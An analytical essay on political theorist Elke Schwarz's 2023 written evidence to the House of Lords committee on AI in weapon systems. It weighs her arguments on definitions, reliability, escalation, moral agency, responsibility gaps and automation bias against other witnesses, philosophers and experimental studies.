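# Elke Schwarz's 2023 evidence to the House of Lords on AI in weapon systems

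## The Lords inquiry and what Schwarz told it

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Some, such as naval guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, are decades old, while others, such as drones that use artificial intelligence to find enemy tanks, are newer. Armed forces want them because they are fast, keep soldiers out of danger and still work when communications fail. Critics fear for civilians, and many object to a machine deciding to kill at all. In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, examined what the United Kingdom should do about these weapons. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, sent the committee written evidence that April. She argued that people who hand targeting to machines lose the ability to make moral decisions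 about killing and to answer for them. She also gave practical warnings about the technology.

The Lords appointed the AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, and it issued a call for evidence on 6 March, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems* (2023). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed the committee, and Lord Lisvane chaired it. Lisvane told Army Technology, a defence trade publication, that he expected human control and international cooperation to be the hardest subjects, and that it would be very optimistic to hope for final answers. The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Schwarz gave her evidence in writing, as submission AIW0009.

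The committee put six questions to everyone:

1. What is an AWS, and should the UK adopt an operative definition?
2. What are the risks, benefits and ethical concerns, and how would AWS change armed forces and combat?
3. What safeguards would make AWS safe, reliable and accountable?
4. Is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, sufficient?
5. Are the government's defence AI strategy and its policy statement "Ambitious, safe, responsible" good enough?
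6. Are the other existing laws and regulations sufficient?

In *Written Evidence (AIW0009)*, Schwarz answered only questions 1, 2 and 5, which she considered within her expertise. She therefore offered the committee no scheme of safeguards and no opinion on whether existing law is adequate.

By 2023, Schwarz had worked on the ethics of military technology for more than a decade and had written a book on it, *Death Machines* (2018). She also belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scholars who campaign for limits on military robots. The Alan Turing Institute now lists her as the committee's vice-chair. Her evidence reflects the settled position she brought to the inquiry.

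### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Schwarz used a 2016 definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which described an AWS as any weapon system "with autonomy in its critical functions". These functions are selecting a target (searching for, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it (using force against, damaging or destroying it). Autonomy in other functions does not make a weapon an AWS, so a drone that navigates by itself but waits for a person to choose the target is not one. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, explained at the first public session that a landmine is a rudimentary AWS (House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 23 March 2023).

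Schwarz liked this wording because it identifies the lethal decision, which is what people dispute, and because lawmakers need a precise description of something to regulate it well. She also complained that Britain had previously used a definition that was "far too broad and elastic". This is puzzling because the Ministry of Defence's 2018 definition required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which critics thought much too narrow. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared twelve official definitions in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* and faulted the British one for a threshold so high that no existing weapon met it. An earlier Lords committee had called the British approach "clearly out of step" with other countries, as the arms-control group Article 36 reported in *Lords AI committee*. Under such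 a definition, a minister could truthfully say that Britain had no plans for autonomous weapons while the armed forces bought weapons that select and attack targets unaided.

Schwarz does not say which wording she had in mind. She may have meant the NATO definition, which Britain had also adopted and which covers any system that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals". Taddeo and Blanchard find that definition too generic. She may instead have been objecting to "elastic" terms such as "understanding", which can mean whatever the user wants. That term has since become even more elastic. Taddeo and Blanchard thought in 2022 that machines were very unlikely ever to grasp higher-level intent, but today's general-purpose models routinely act on loosely worded instructions. The greater precision Schwarz recommends would fix either problem. Britain had no operational definition when she wrote,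 and the government later declined to adopt one.

At the first session, the lawyers Noam Lubell of the University of Essex and Daragh Murray of Queen Mary doubted that a definition of AWS was the right place to start. They pointed out that an army may use AI to identify a target and then send an ordinary fighter jet to attack it. That strike involves no AWS, but AI has still done much of what worries people. Hinds replied that a system which only advises leaves the decision with a human and so raises different legal issues. Schwarz's concerns extend beyond the weapons her definition covers. She objects to AI-enabled systems generally where the machine does more and more of the deciding, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

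### The Phalanx test

The definition may also cover weapons she is not worried about. Phalanx is a close-range defensive gun on most of the Royal Navy's major ships. Its crew can operate it manually or let it identify incoming targets and open fire by itself. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative member of the committee, raised it when the Lords debated the committee's report on 19 April 2024. He said he would be surprised if the navy were not using the gun in automatic mode in the Red Sea, where Houthi missiles were a constant threat (Hansard, 2024). It saves sailors' lives, and he thought people should be careful about wanting to stop all lethal robots.

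Phalanx in automatic mode is an AWS under the ICRC's definition. Hinds had said the same of warship air defences in general, and she did not think it a problem, because the ICRC defines AWS widely but would prohibit only those whose effects people cannot control and limit and those that apply force against persons. For the rest it wants restrictions on duration, location and type of target. A missile in flight suits that approach well because it remains a military object, whereas a hospital might be used as a base for a week and then become a hospital again.

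Hamilton had already raised this example a year before the debate. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 27 April, he asks Verity Coyle of Amnesty International whether she would scrap Phalanx. She answers that she wants a complete ban on AWS that target human beings, and Hamilton points out that an attacking aircraft has a human being in it. Coyle says that missile control systems already operate under IHL. When Lisvane suggests that she would therefore ban the gun, she replies, "If it is targeting humans, yes." A rule against targeting people is therefore harder to apply than it sounds, because military objects can have people inside them.

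Schwarz's most careful conclusion is that AWS "cannot be responsibly employed", at this stage, in highly dynamic battlegrounds or against humans. The gun falls outside that conclusion, or nearly so, when it fires at a missile over open water. The task is narrow, the target resembles little else in the sky, and she accepts that AI is good at clearly delineated tasks in closed environments. Firing in a crowded shipping lane under civilian air traffic would be a harder case, and firing at a piloted aircraft would be harder still.

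But she also writes, with no exception for defensive guns, that human deference to machines, poor information and the speed of events together "eradicate" people's ability to take responsibility for what they do with AWS. That is hard to believe of Phalanx. A captain who switches the gun to automatic knows what kind of thing it will shoot at and why there will be no time to consult anyone, and can take responsibility for that choice. The broad claim must be narrowed to her more careful one to fit this example.

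### Warnings about unreliable machines

Machine-learning systems learn to recognise targets from examples, but Schwarz argued that good examples of battles are scarce, so developers build and test on limited samples, some of them synthetic. She expected the resulting systems to be biased and also brittle, meaning that they fail when conditions differ from those in training. She thought they were nowhere near able to tell friend from foe in the mess of a real battlefield. Some error is also "a feature, not a bug", in her words, because the systems' outputs are probabilistic.

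Schwarz also raised problems with testing. States that race to be first will tend to test too little, and a weapon can be fully tested only in battle. AI needs frequent updates to keep working as conditions change, and each update makes the weapon slightly different. Schwarz asked how anyone could validate a system that might need validating daily, and whether a commander could still know such a weapon well enough to be responsible for it.

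Taddeo and Blanchard describe the legal side of the same difficulty. International law obliges states to review new weapons before using them, but a system that keeps learning in the field is no longer the one the reviewers approved. An army could freeze the software between reviews, but it would then be fighting with a weapon fitted to earlier conditions, which is the dilemma Schwarz describes.

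Other witnesses supported her in part. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at Oxford, told the committee that limited predictability is intrinsic to AI and that better knowledge of the systems will not remove it. She suggested ways to manage it, such as running a copy of the weapon's software under controlled conditions and flagging when the deployed version starts to behave differently. Murray was more hopeful, arguing that AI might do better than people at some tasks, such as identifying an enemy tank, because it takes in more information and does not suffer from fatigue, adrenaline or a wish for revenge. Hinds objected that this compares a bad human decision with a hypothetically good machine one, and that nobody has the evidence to support it.

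The same objection applies to Schwarz. She concedes that much of the debate is hypothetical and that concrete data are hard to find, yet a few paragraphs later she calls it "impossible" to train such a system properly. She reports no trials or error rates. Her six footnotes all cite her own publications in support of her ethical and political points, and her technical paragraphs have no footnotes.

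Those paragraphs describe the AI of April 2023. Their claim that AI is good only for narrow tasks in closed environments is no longer true of AI in general. It is harder to judge whether the claim still holds for targeting in battle. Forces are increasingly developing and deploying these weapons in the air, on land and at sea, according to the ICRC, whose *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) has a section on existing military practice. But the fact that an army has deployed a weapon doesn't show that the weapon is reliable.

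Alexander Blanchard, then at the Alan Turing Institute, told the committee in 2023 why public evidence on autonomous weapon systems is so uncertain. A United Nations report had named the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as the first such system in use, but it was unclear whether its operators had switched on the autonomous mode. He said manufacturers advertise full autonomy because it sells, then revise the specification after the publicity.

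Better engineering would not remove another kind of unpredictability. According to the ICRC (2026), a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised target profile. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. Even if the weapon recognised tanks perfectly, its user would not know which tanks it was about to destroy.

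### Warnings that better machines would not answer

Better AI would weaken Schwarz's warnings about data, brittleness and error. It would only partly answer her point about testing, because a commander has to keep up with a weapon that changes every week even if each change is an improvement. Her other warnings do not depend on AI performing badly, and better AI could worsen several of the problems she describes.

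Proliferation is the clearest example. The components of these weapons also have civilian uses, which makes them cheap to acquire and hard to regulate. Schwarz points to drones, which have spread to both governments and armed groups. Cheap weapons will presumably spread faster if they work.

She also expects autonomous weapons to make force more tempting, because they save money and shift risk from a country's own troops to the population on the other side. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, she argued from more than a decade of drone strikes that greater precision does civilians little good if commanders order strikes more readily. For example, if precision halves the deaths per strike but the number of strikes triples, total deaths rise by half. Lubell described how the law could lead to the same result. IHL forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain,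 so a precision weapon makes some otherwise unlawful strikes lawful, and forces then carry them out. The argument depends on the extra strikes outweighing the extra precision, and neither of them offered counts to show that they do.

Schwarz runs together two ways that AI in weapon systems could cause escalation. The first is "system fog", the confusion that follows when nobody is sure what the machines will do, which reliable AI would reduce. The second is speed, because removing people from the chain of action leaves fewer points at which somebody can stop. Two reliable systems that responded to each other within seconds could still start a fight between two states that neither government chose. She quotes a Philippine official, Carlos Sorreta, who told a 2023 summit on military AI that delays in armed conflict leave room for diplomacy. The ICRC still listed escalation among the dangers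 of AWS in 2026.

Schwarz's last practical warning was that whichever ally leads in developing the technology would set the terms of its use. Britain was taking part in Project Convergence, an American programme of exercises that link different forces and technologies into one network, and she told Computer Weekly that the United States would end up with more say than Britain over what the limits should be. Refusing American systems becomes harder as they improve. She accepts that allied cooperation is desirable and wants limits on how closely two militaries' systems interlock, but does not say where they should fall.

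Schwarz also does not work out what Britain might lose by holding back. Hamilton argued in 2024 that Britain would be at a serious disadvantage if its enemies adopted AI enthusiastically and it did not. Schwarz answers that sort of reasoning mostly by warning against undue urgency and against treating war as an engineering problem. She advised the committee that a responsible approach to AI includes "knowing where and when NOT to use it". She thought the ministry's ethical principles for AI were a good start, provided that the armed forces used them as a guide for restricting the technology, above all in weapons.

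## Moral agency and the responsibility gap

The main objection in Schwarz's evidence is about the people who use autonomous weapons, so better machines would not obviously remove it. Schwarz makes the argument in scattered paragraphs. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Ethics is something people have to keep doing. It means judging particular situations and taking responsibility for what one does in them.
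2. Nobody can program this activity into a machine or delegate it to one.
3. AI is more than a tool. It changes the habits, outlook and aims of the people who use it, and steers them towards speed and efficiency.
4. So when armed forces hand targeting to machines, people do less moral judging.
5. People who do less of it become worse at it.
6. When a machine has chosen the target, it is also unclear who is responsible if the killing was wrong.
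7. At this stage, therefore, nobody can responsibly use AWS against people or on fast-changing battlefields.

The committee called what is at stake "moral agency", the capacity to judge what is right, act on that judgement and answer for the act. Schwarz does not use the phrase in her submission, writing instead of "moral competencies" and "moral responsibility". The phrase is part of her academic vocabulary, though. One article she cites is about the "de-skilled moral agent", and in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) she defines moral agency as the capacity "not simply to have, but also to take moral responsibility".

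Steps 5 and 6 are different claims, although Schwarz puts them in one paragraph as if they were a single worry. An officer whose judgement has weakened from lack of practice may approve a terrible strike and be fully to blame. But if a thoughtful, practised officer launches a well-tested weapon that does something nobody could have foreseen, it may be unfair to blame anyone. Psychologists could measure a loss of skill, and training might repair it, but training would not settle the philosophical question of whether blame is fair.

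### Can ethics be programmed?

Schwarz calls the idea of programming ethics into a weapon a "red herring". Her reason, given in a 2025 essay, is that people learn to make moral decisions by living with others, trusting them and being vulnerable to them, and the questions they face often stay open. Software works best on questions that have a final answer, but she told the Carnegie Council that ethics is a practice that is "never really finished".

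Schwarz thinks philosophers helped to hide this difference. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody acts to save them by killing one, and philosophers vary the details to see which ones change the verdict. She believes this exercise trains people to treat human beings as variables, which makes it seem natural to let a machine do the calculation.

Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, gave the committee a more specific version of this argument in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*. Enemark points out that an attacker weighing civilian harm against military gain would need a common unit for a human life and a military objective, and there is none. Telling civilians from combatants is no easier to compute. A camera can detect the shape of a rifle, but someone still has to judge who is carrying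 it and why.

These arguments are good reasons to deny that a weapon is a moral agent, but weaker reasons to deny that it could act as a good moral agent would. The roboticist Ron Arkin's argument requires only that a weapon could act this way. According to a summary quoted in Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), Arkin holds that engineers could program autonomous weapons never to break the laws of war. The weapons would not take revenge or get scared. A machine does not need to understand mercy to avoid shooting at ambulances. The word "programmed" also fits older software better than current models, which learn patterns of moral judgement from human writing and can discuss a hard case sensibly.

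Schwarz could accept all of this, because she defines ethics to include taking responsibility, and a system that gives good answers still doesn't do that. But this makes her second premise true largely by definition, and it doesn't answer Arkin's practical question of whether machines would kill fewer innocent people.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller pressed that question in a 2023 article. He argues that, when it comes to obeying IHL, "humans are the problem, not the solution" (quoted in Schwarz and Renic 2025). He lists the biases that distort soldiers' decisions, among them overconfidence and stereotyping, and thinks that critics of AWS idealise human judgement. In their reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and the ethicist of war Neil Renic deny this. They call humanity "an endless disappointment in war" and accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with imaginary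 machines. For example, he supports his confidence in machine vision with a figure of nearly 95% from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels.

That is a fair reply, but it depends on the state of the technology, and such replies date quickly. Heller also objects that an argument based on duty or dignity would forbid autonomous weapons even if they saved civilians, and this objection does not date. Suppose that soldiers on some operation would kill a hundred civilians by mistake and machines would kill sixty. Schwarz writes in her 2025 essay that counting the dead is not enough, so she seems committed to sending the soldiers, even though forty more civilians would die. She could repeat her warning that cheap, safe machines would lead to more operations. She may be right, but her argument would then rest on a prediction about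 numbers rather than on the nature of ethics.

### Losing moral skill

Schwarz's fuller answer to Arkin is that anger and fear are not the only causes of atrocity. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), she and Renic argue that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic, and that autonomous weapons would remove the passion and intensify the system. They take their account of how this happens from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken people's inhibitions:

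- **Authorisation:** people more readily condone violence that an authority approves. Renic and Schwarz think that a computer can become such an authority, because operators rarely understand how it reached its answer and assume that it knows better.
- **Routinisation:** an organisation divides the work into small technical tasks, so fewer moments arise at which anyone would ask a moral question.
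- **Dehumanisation:** the victims come to seem less than human. An AI system identifies a person as a statistical match, and the people working with it may come to see the target that way too.

Their main American example is the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to run the war on data, and the key figure was the body count. Soldiers were pressed to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and "suspected enemy" came to include almost anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes. The American drone programme is a milder and more recent case. Officials first justified it as a way to kill confirmed, high-level terrorists, but the criteria loosened as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the programme "starts giving you the illusion that it is not war".

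Renic and Schwarz insist that they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide or other historical mass killing. Even so, the history only partly supports the claim about skill. The people who did the killing in Vietnam had all the moral agency that Schwarz wants to preserve, and it did not stop them. The case does show that routinely applying a bad category can kill a great many people. A machine would apply the category faster and would never refuse, whereas a soldier sometimes does. That is a good reason to want people in the process, but it is not evidence that their judgement decays when they work with machines.

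Two of the article's own footnotes also support the opposing view. According to one, close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from human misidentification. Better sensors might prevent such mistakes, as Arkin would expect. The other footnote suggests that drone operators were not morally numb. It places dehumanisation in the drone programme mainly among policymakers and notes that many accounts of the operators describe severe psychological strain and intimacy with the people they watched.

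Some testimony supports Schwarz. In the Lords debate of April 2024, the Bishop of Newcastle quoted an intelligence officer who had used an AI targeting system: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier" (Hansard). But one officer's remark cannot establish a general loss of skill. That would require comparing the same people's judgement before and after they worked with such systems, and Renic and Schwarz offer no such comparison.

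They also disagree with some of their opponents about whether the change would be bad. The philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio and his colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons could relieve soldiers of the burden of killing and spare them moral injury, the lasting harm of taking part in something they believe is wrong. Schwarz thinks people who decide to kill should feel that burden, because wrestling with it is part of being responsible. The two sides could agree on what happens to operators and still disagree about this.

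### Who can fairly be blamed?

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. We normally hold the maker or the operator responsible for what a machine does, because one of them controls it. Matthias argued that if the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither can predict its behaviour well enough to be blamed for it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* credits Robert Sparrow with the fullest development of the argument.

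Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had detected the surrender and bombed the soldiers for a reason, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects each.

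- **The programmers:** they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, in which case the army took the risk. And if the machine really makes its own choices, those choices go beyond what the programmers put into it. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commander:** the officer who sent the aircraft knew that it might go wrong. But the order did not settle whom it would attack. The more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice.
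- **The machine:** holding something responsible involves being able to punish it, and it is hard to see how anyone could punish a machine that cannot suffer.

Sparrow thinks that nobody can be held responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes, and that this makes the weapon unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be. He says the least we owe our enemies is to value their lives enough that someone must answer for their deaths, and that otherwise we treat them like vermin.

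Schwarz appeals to the responsibility gap, but she cannot simply adopt Sparrow's version of it. Sparrow imagines a machine that acts on its own "beliefs", "desires" and "values", and he says that ordinary fire-and-forget weapons raise no new ethical questions. Schwarz denies that machines have anything like this understanding. If the weapon is only an artefact, the commander cannot say that somebody else made the choice. Her case therefore has to rest, as Matthias's did, on the fact that people cannot predict or understand what the weapon will do. She says that the question of who is responsible is "extremely fuzzy", which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody is.

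The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that commanders do have the control that matters, since they decide whether to deploy the weapon, and so they are responsible for deploying something they cannot predict. This seems right about reckless commanders. A man who lets a dog of unknown temper loose in a playground cannot excuse himself by saying that nobody knew which child it would bite. The objection is less convincing where the weapon has passed hard tests, the risk is low and the military need is real, because the commander may have done nothing wrong even if the weapon kills a family.

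But then the death looks like an accident, and accidents have always happened in war. Sparrow accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons, including anti-personnel mines, for which that is the typical result. So the size of the gap depends partly on how often the weapons would cause terrible outcomes that careful commanders didn't expect, which can't be worked out by reasoning alone.

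Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, ask whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, and deny that responsibility is the crucial question. On their view, civilians might reasonably prefer a lower risk of death to a guarantee that someone could be blamed for it. Sparrow would reply that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

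In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard also proposed closing the gap with a "moral gambit". As *A Moral Bind?* (2023) summarises it, armed forces may use an AWS only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for anything it does that nobody could have predicted or intended. That person must know the risks and must volunteer, because moral responsibility accepted under orders would not be genuine. Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, including those meant to destroy equipment, and rule it out for weapons meant to kill people, so it does not help Schwarz's opponents with the case that worries her most.

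Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces who sat on the committee, saw less of a problem. In UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), the transcript of the April hearing, he says that legal responsibility stays with whoever delegated authority to the system. His answer concerns accountability, which an institution can assign by rule. Taddeo's reply was about moral responsibility, because she feared that an officer would have to answer for a weapon he could neither control nor understand. Enemark calls such a person a "scapegoat", whose punishment leaves the real source of the wrong unaddressed.

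Schwarz and Renic add that setting up a weapon whose exact targets nobody can know is different from deciding, in the moment, to kill someone. Heller had pointed out that soldiers already fire into areas without knowing who is there, a practice called reconnaissance by fire. Schwarz and Renic answer that these soldiers still understand what it means to kill a human being, but an officer who launches an autonomous weapon understands this too.

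### A battalion that has given up

Earl Attlee, a Conservative peer, gave an example in the 2024 debate that tests most of these arguments. A British officer controls a drone and has read an intelligence summary suggesting that enemy forces are losing cohesion. The drone finds an enemy armoured battalion with its vehicles parked close together in a square, in the open and without camouflage, and its soldiers sitting round campfires a few hundred metres away. Attlee thought that any competent officer would see that the unit had capitulated and should not be attacked, but that a drone with AI might not.

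Heller has written that some demands of IHL, including recognising surrender, "involve little more than object recognition". Attlee's battalion is a good counterexample. The drone could correctly recognise every vehicle and soldier and still miss the evidence of surrender, because nobody is waving a white flag. That evidence lies in how the vehicles are parked, where the men are sitting and what is in the intelligence summary. The law may not even protect these soldiers yet, since it requires them to clearly express an intention to surrender. An officer who held fire might be showing the restraint Enemark describes when he says that people sometimes decline to kill though the rules permit it.

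A weapon that attacks whatever matches the profile of a tank would get this example wrong. A present-day general-purpose model, given the same pictures and summary, might well work out that the battalion had given up, so the example does not rule out a machine getting this right. It remains an open question whether an army could rely on such a model to do so under jamming and against an enemy who stages false surrenders.

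If the officer lets the drone choose for itself and it destroys the battalion, there is no responsibility gap in the case as Attlee tells it. The officer is to blame because he had read the summary, had reason to expect units like this one, and sent a weapon that could not recognise them. To get a gap, we have to change the story so that the summary arrives after the launch and enemy jamming prevents a recall. The officer may then be blameless, but he would be equally blameless if he had fired a long-range missile at a unit that surrendered while the missile was in the air.

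The example better supports Schwarz's other claim. In both versions of the story, nobody looked at the campfires and thought about what they meant, and a person who had might have spared several hundred lives. The absence of that human judgment is a real loss whether or not anyone is to blame. Attlee doubted that armies could realistically avoid it. He expected that a country fighting for survival, as Ukraine is, would have to let its drones choose their own targets once the enemy had learned to jam the link to their operators.

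### The ministry's five principles

The Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI in June 2022, in the policy statement "Ambitious, safe, responsible":

- **Human-centricity:** the ministry must consider the full range of effects that a system has on people.
- **Responsibility:** it must be clear which humans are responsible for a system and how they control it.
- **Understanding:** the relevant people must understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role.
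- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible must act to reduce the risk of unintended bias and harm.
- **Reliability:** the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

After attending a Royal Air Force workshop on the principles in 2022, Schwarz came to think that they were really "core challenges", which the armed forces would often be unable to meet. She doubted that anyone could keep understanding a system whose reasoning may be unintelligible and which changes with every update. She saw no clear way to eliminate bias. She also thought there was a "perhaps irresolvable tension" in the idea of human-centric military AI.

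In her sharpest criticism, Schwarz wrote that autonomous weapons aimed at people could count as responsible only if the ministry defined the word "in a very narrow and technical sense". She does not spell that sense out, but it could mean that the weapon has passed its review and a trained officer is on record as having signed for it, even if the officer had no real idea whom it would kill. She argued that such a definition would also break the ministry's own principles. Their text supports her, since it includes the statement, quoted by Enemark, that the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes "is essential".

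Taddeo, who sat on the ministry's AI ethics advisory panel, also thought that the principles were too general to apply as they stood. She proposed working with engineers to set measurable thresholds, for example for how transparent a system must be. Schwarz distrusts this approach. She told the committee that ethical principles "are not recipes", and in a later essay she warned against treating the laws of war as a checklist. A team that has passed every threshold may indeed conclude that it has no more thinking to do. But an official deciding whether to buy a weapon needs some way to tell which principles it meets, and Schwarz's evidence does not provide one.

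## Three limits on human control over targeting

Schwarz gives three reasons why, when AI finds the targets, officers may sign off on strikes they hardly decided on. Automation bias leads people to defer to the machine, especially when time is short. They also get most of their information about the situation through the machine, and they seldom know what data its developers trained it on. Finally, armed forces buy such systems to act faster, which leaves less time to think. In her view, these limits "eradicate" moral decision-making.

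Suppose a system marks a warehouse as a rocket store and recommends an attack within four minutes, before the rockets move. The officer who has to approve the attack notices washing on a line outside, but she may assume the system has already taken it into account. Her screen doesn't show that the system was trained to recognise rocket stores using pictures of another country, or that families moved into the building last month. A colleague who knows the district could tell her about the families, but reaching him would take ten minutes.

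The limits also reinforce one another. The officer relies on the machine because she is short of time. If every officer does the same, the army will see less reason to employ people who know the district. Once she has no such people to call, an extra hour would not help her much.

Decision-support systems recommend targets for people to approve. Most of the evidence about human control concerns these systems, including those that Israel used in Gaza and the United States used against Iran. Although they are not autonomous weapon systems, they are a fair test of Schwarz's claim. If people exercise no real judgement even when they must approve each target, they are unlikely to exercise more over a weapon that does not need their approval.

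### Do people defer to the machine?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results. Volunteers saw eight images of possible drone targets, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

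The robot's responses were random, but when it disagreed with volunteers, they changed their answers 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% of the time in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in those disagreements fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. A plain machine that answered through a text box had almost as much influence as a talking humanoid.

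The volunteers who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at only about 50 out of 100. Someone who is close to guessing and believes that the robot is competent has a good reason to follow it, so what looks like blind obedience was reasonable given what the volunteers believed. They were wrong about the robot's competence, but they had no way to find out, because nobody told them which answers were right. Much of the deference therefore came from the ignorance that Schwarz lists as a separate limit. Holbrook and colleagues also point out that their task does not resemble real military procedure and that they did not test soldiers.

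Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task they could check for themselves. They had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and people could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A moderate background therefore seems to make people most willing to follow AI advice. But the study counted switches towards good and bad advice in the same way, so it measured how much people relied on AI and not how often it misled them.

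Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated the two in *What is Human in Judgment*. They gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, where people could see the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

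Training may explain the difference, but the comparison cannot prove it. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for people's knowledge of AI and their skill at the task, but the cadets had also chosen the army, and they took the test three years later than the civilians. The conditions of a 12-minute survey for a little course credit are also very different from those of war.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes a larger study in a more realistic setting, with two experiments on a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, the 2,015 participants were Israeli military personnel, and they tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. The researchers write for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the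 information came from human intelligence officers. The researchers found no automation bias, but they warn against relying too much on one study.

These results are hard to reconcile with the word "eradicate", but they are less reassuring about systems that are nearly always right. The advice in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, and a real army would not keep such a system for long. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people wrongly defer to automation more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

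Even specialists doing their own job can be misled by a machine they have come to trust. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

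Both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust of automated military systems have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths after their crews, following established practice, left the automated settings on. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down.

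Schwarz is chiefly worried about moral decisions, however, and spotting aircraft is not one. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested moral judgement directly. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot moved towards that option, as did ten of the 21 with a human. When they received the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 moved again.

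Many cadets changed their minds about mass killing twice in one sitting, which is disturbing, but the human adviser changed as many minds as the robot. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant difference between AI and human guidance when 295 members of the public judged whether faces were real or synthetic. One of the study's co-authors was from Britain's defence laboratory. Participants agreed with wrong guidance on about 17 faces out of 40, but they would have misjudged about 13 without guidance, based on the accuracy of an earlier group. Some of what Schwarz attributes to machines may simply be the effect of receiving advice.

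### What the screen leaves out

In most of these experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. An officer at a targeting screen may never have that chance, because the system selects and orders what she sees. Pearson and colleagues describe how order affects fingerprint examiners, who work from a computer's ranked list of possible matches. Although examiners can see every print, they wrongly accept more candidates near the top of the list and wrongly dismiss more of those further down.

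The problem is worse if the system leaves the right option off its list. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2026) distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. If the system has already removed the other options, even a sceptical commander has nothing to compare. Telling her to be more critical would not help her notice a target, or a reason to hold fire, that the system never showed her.

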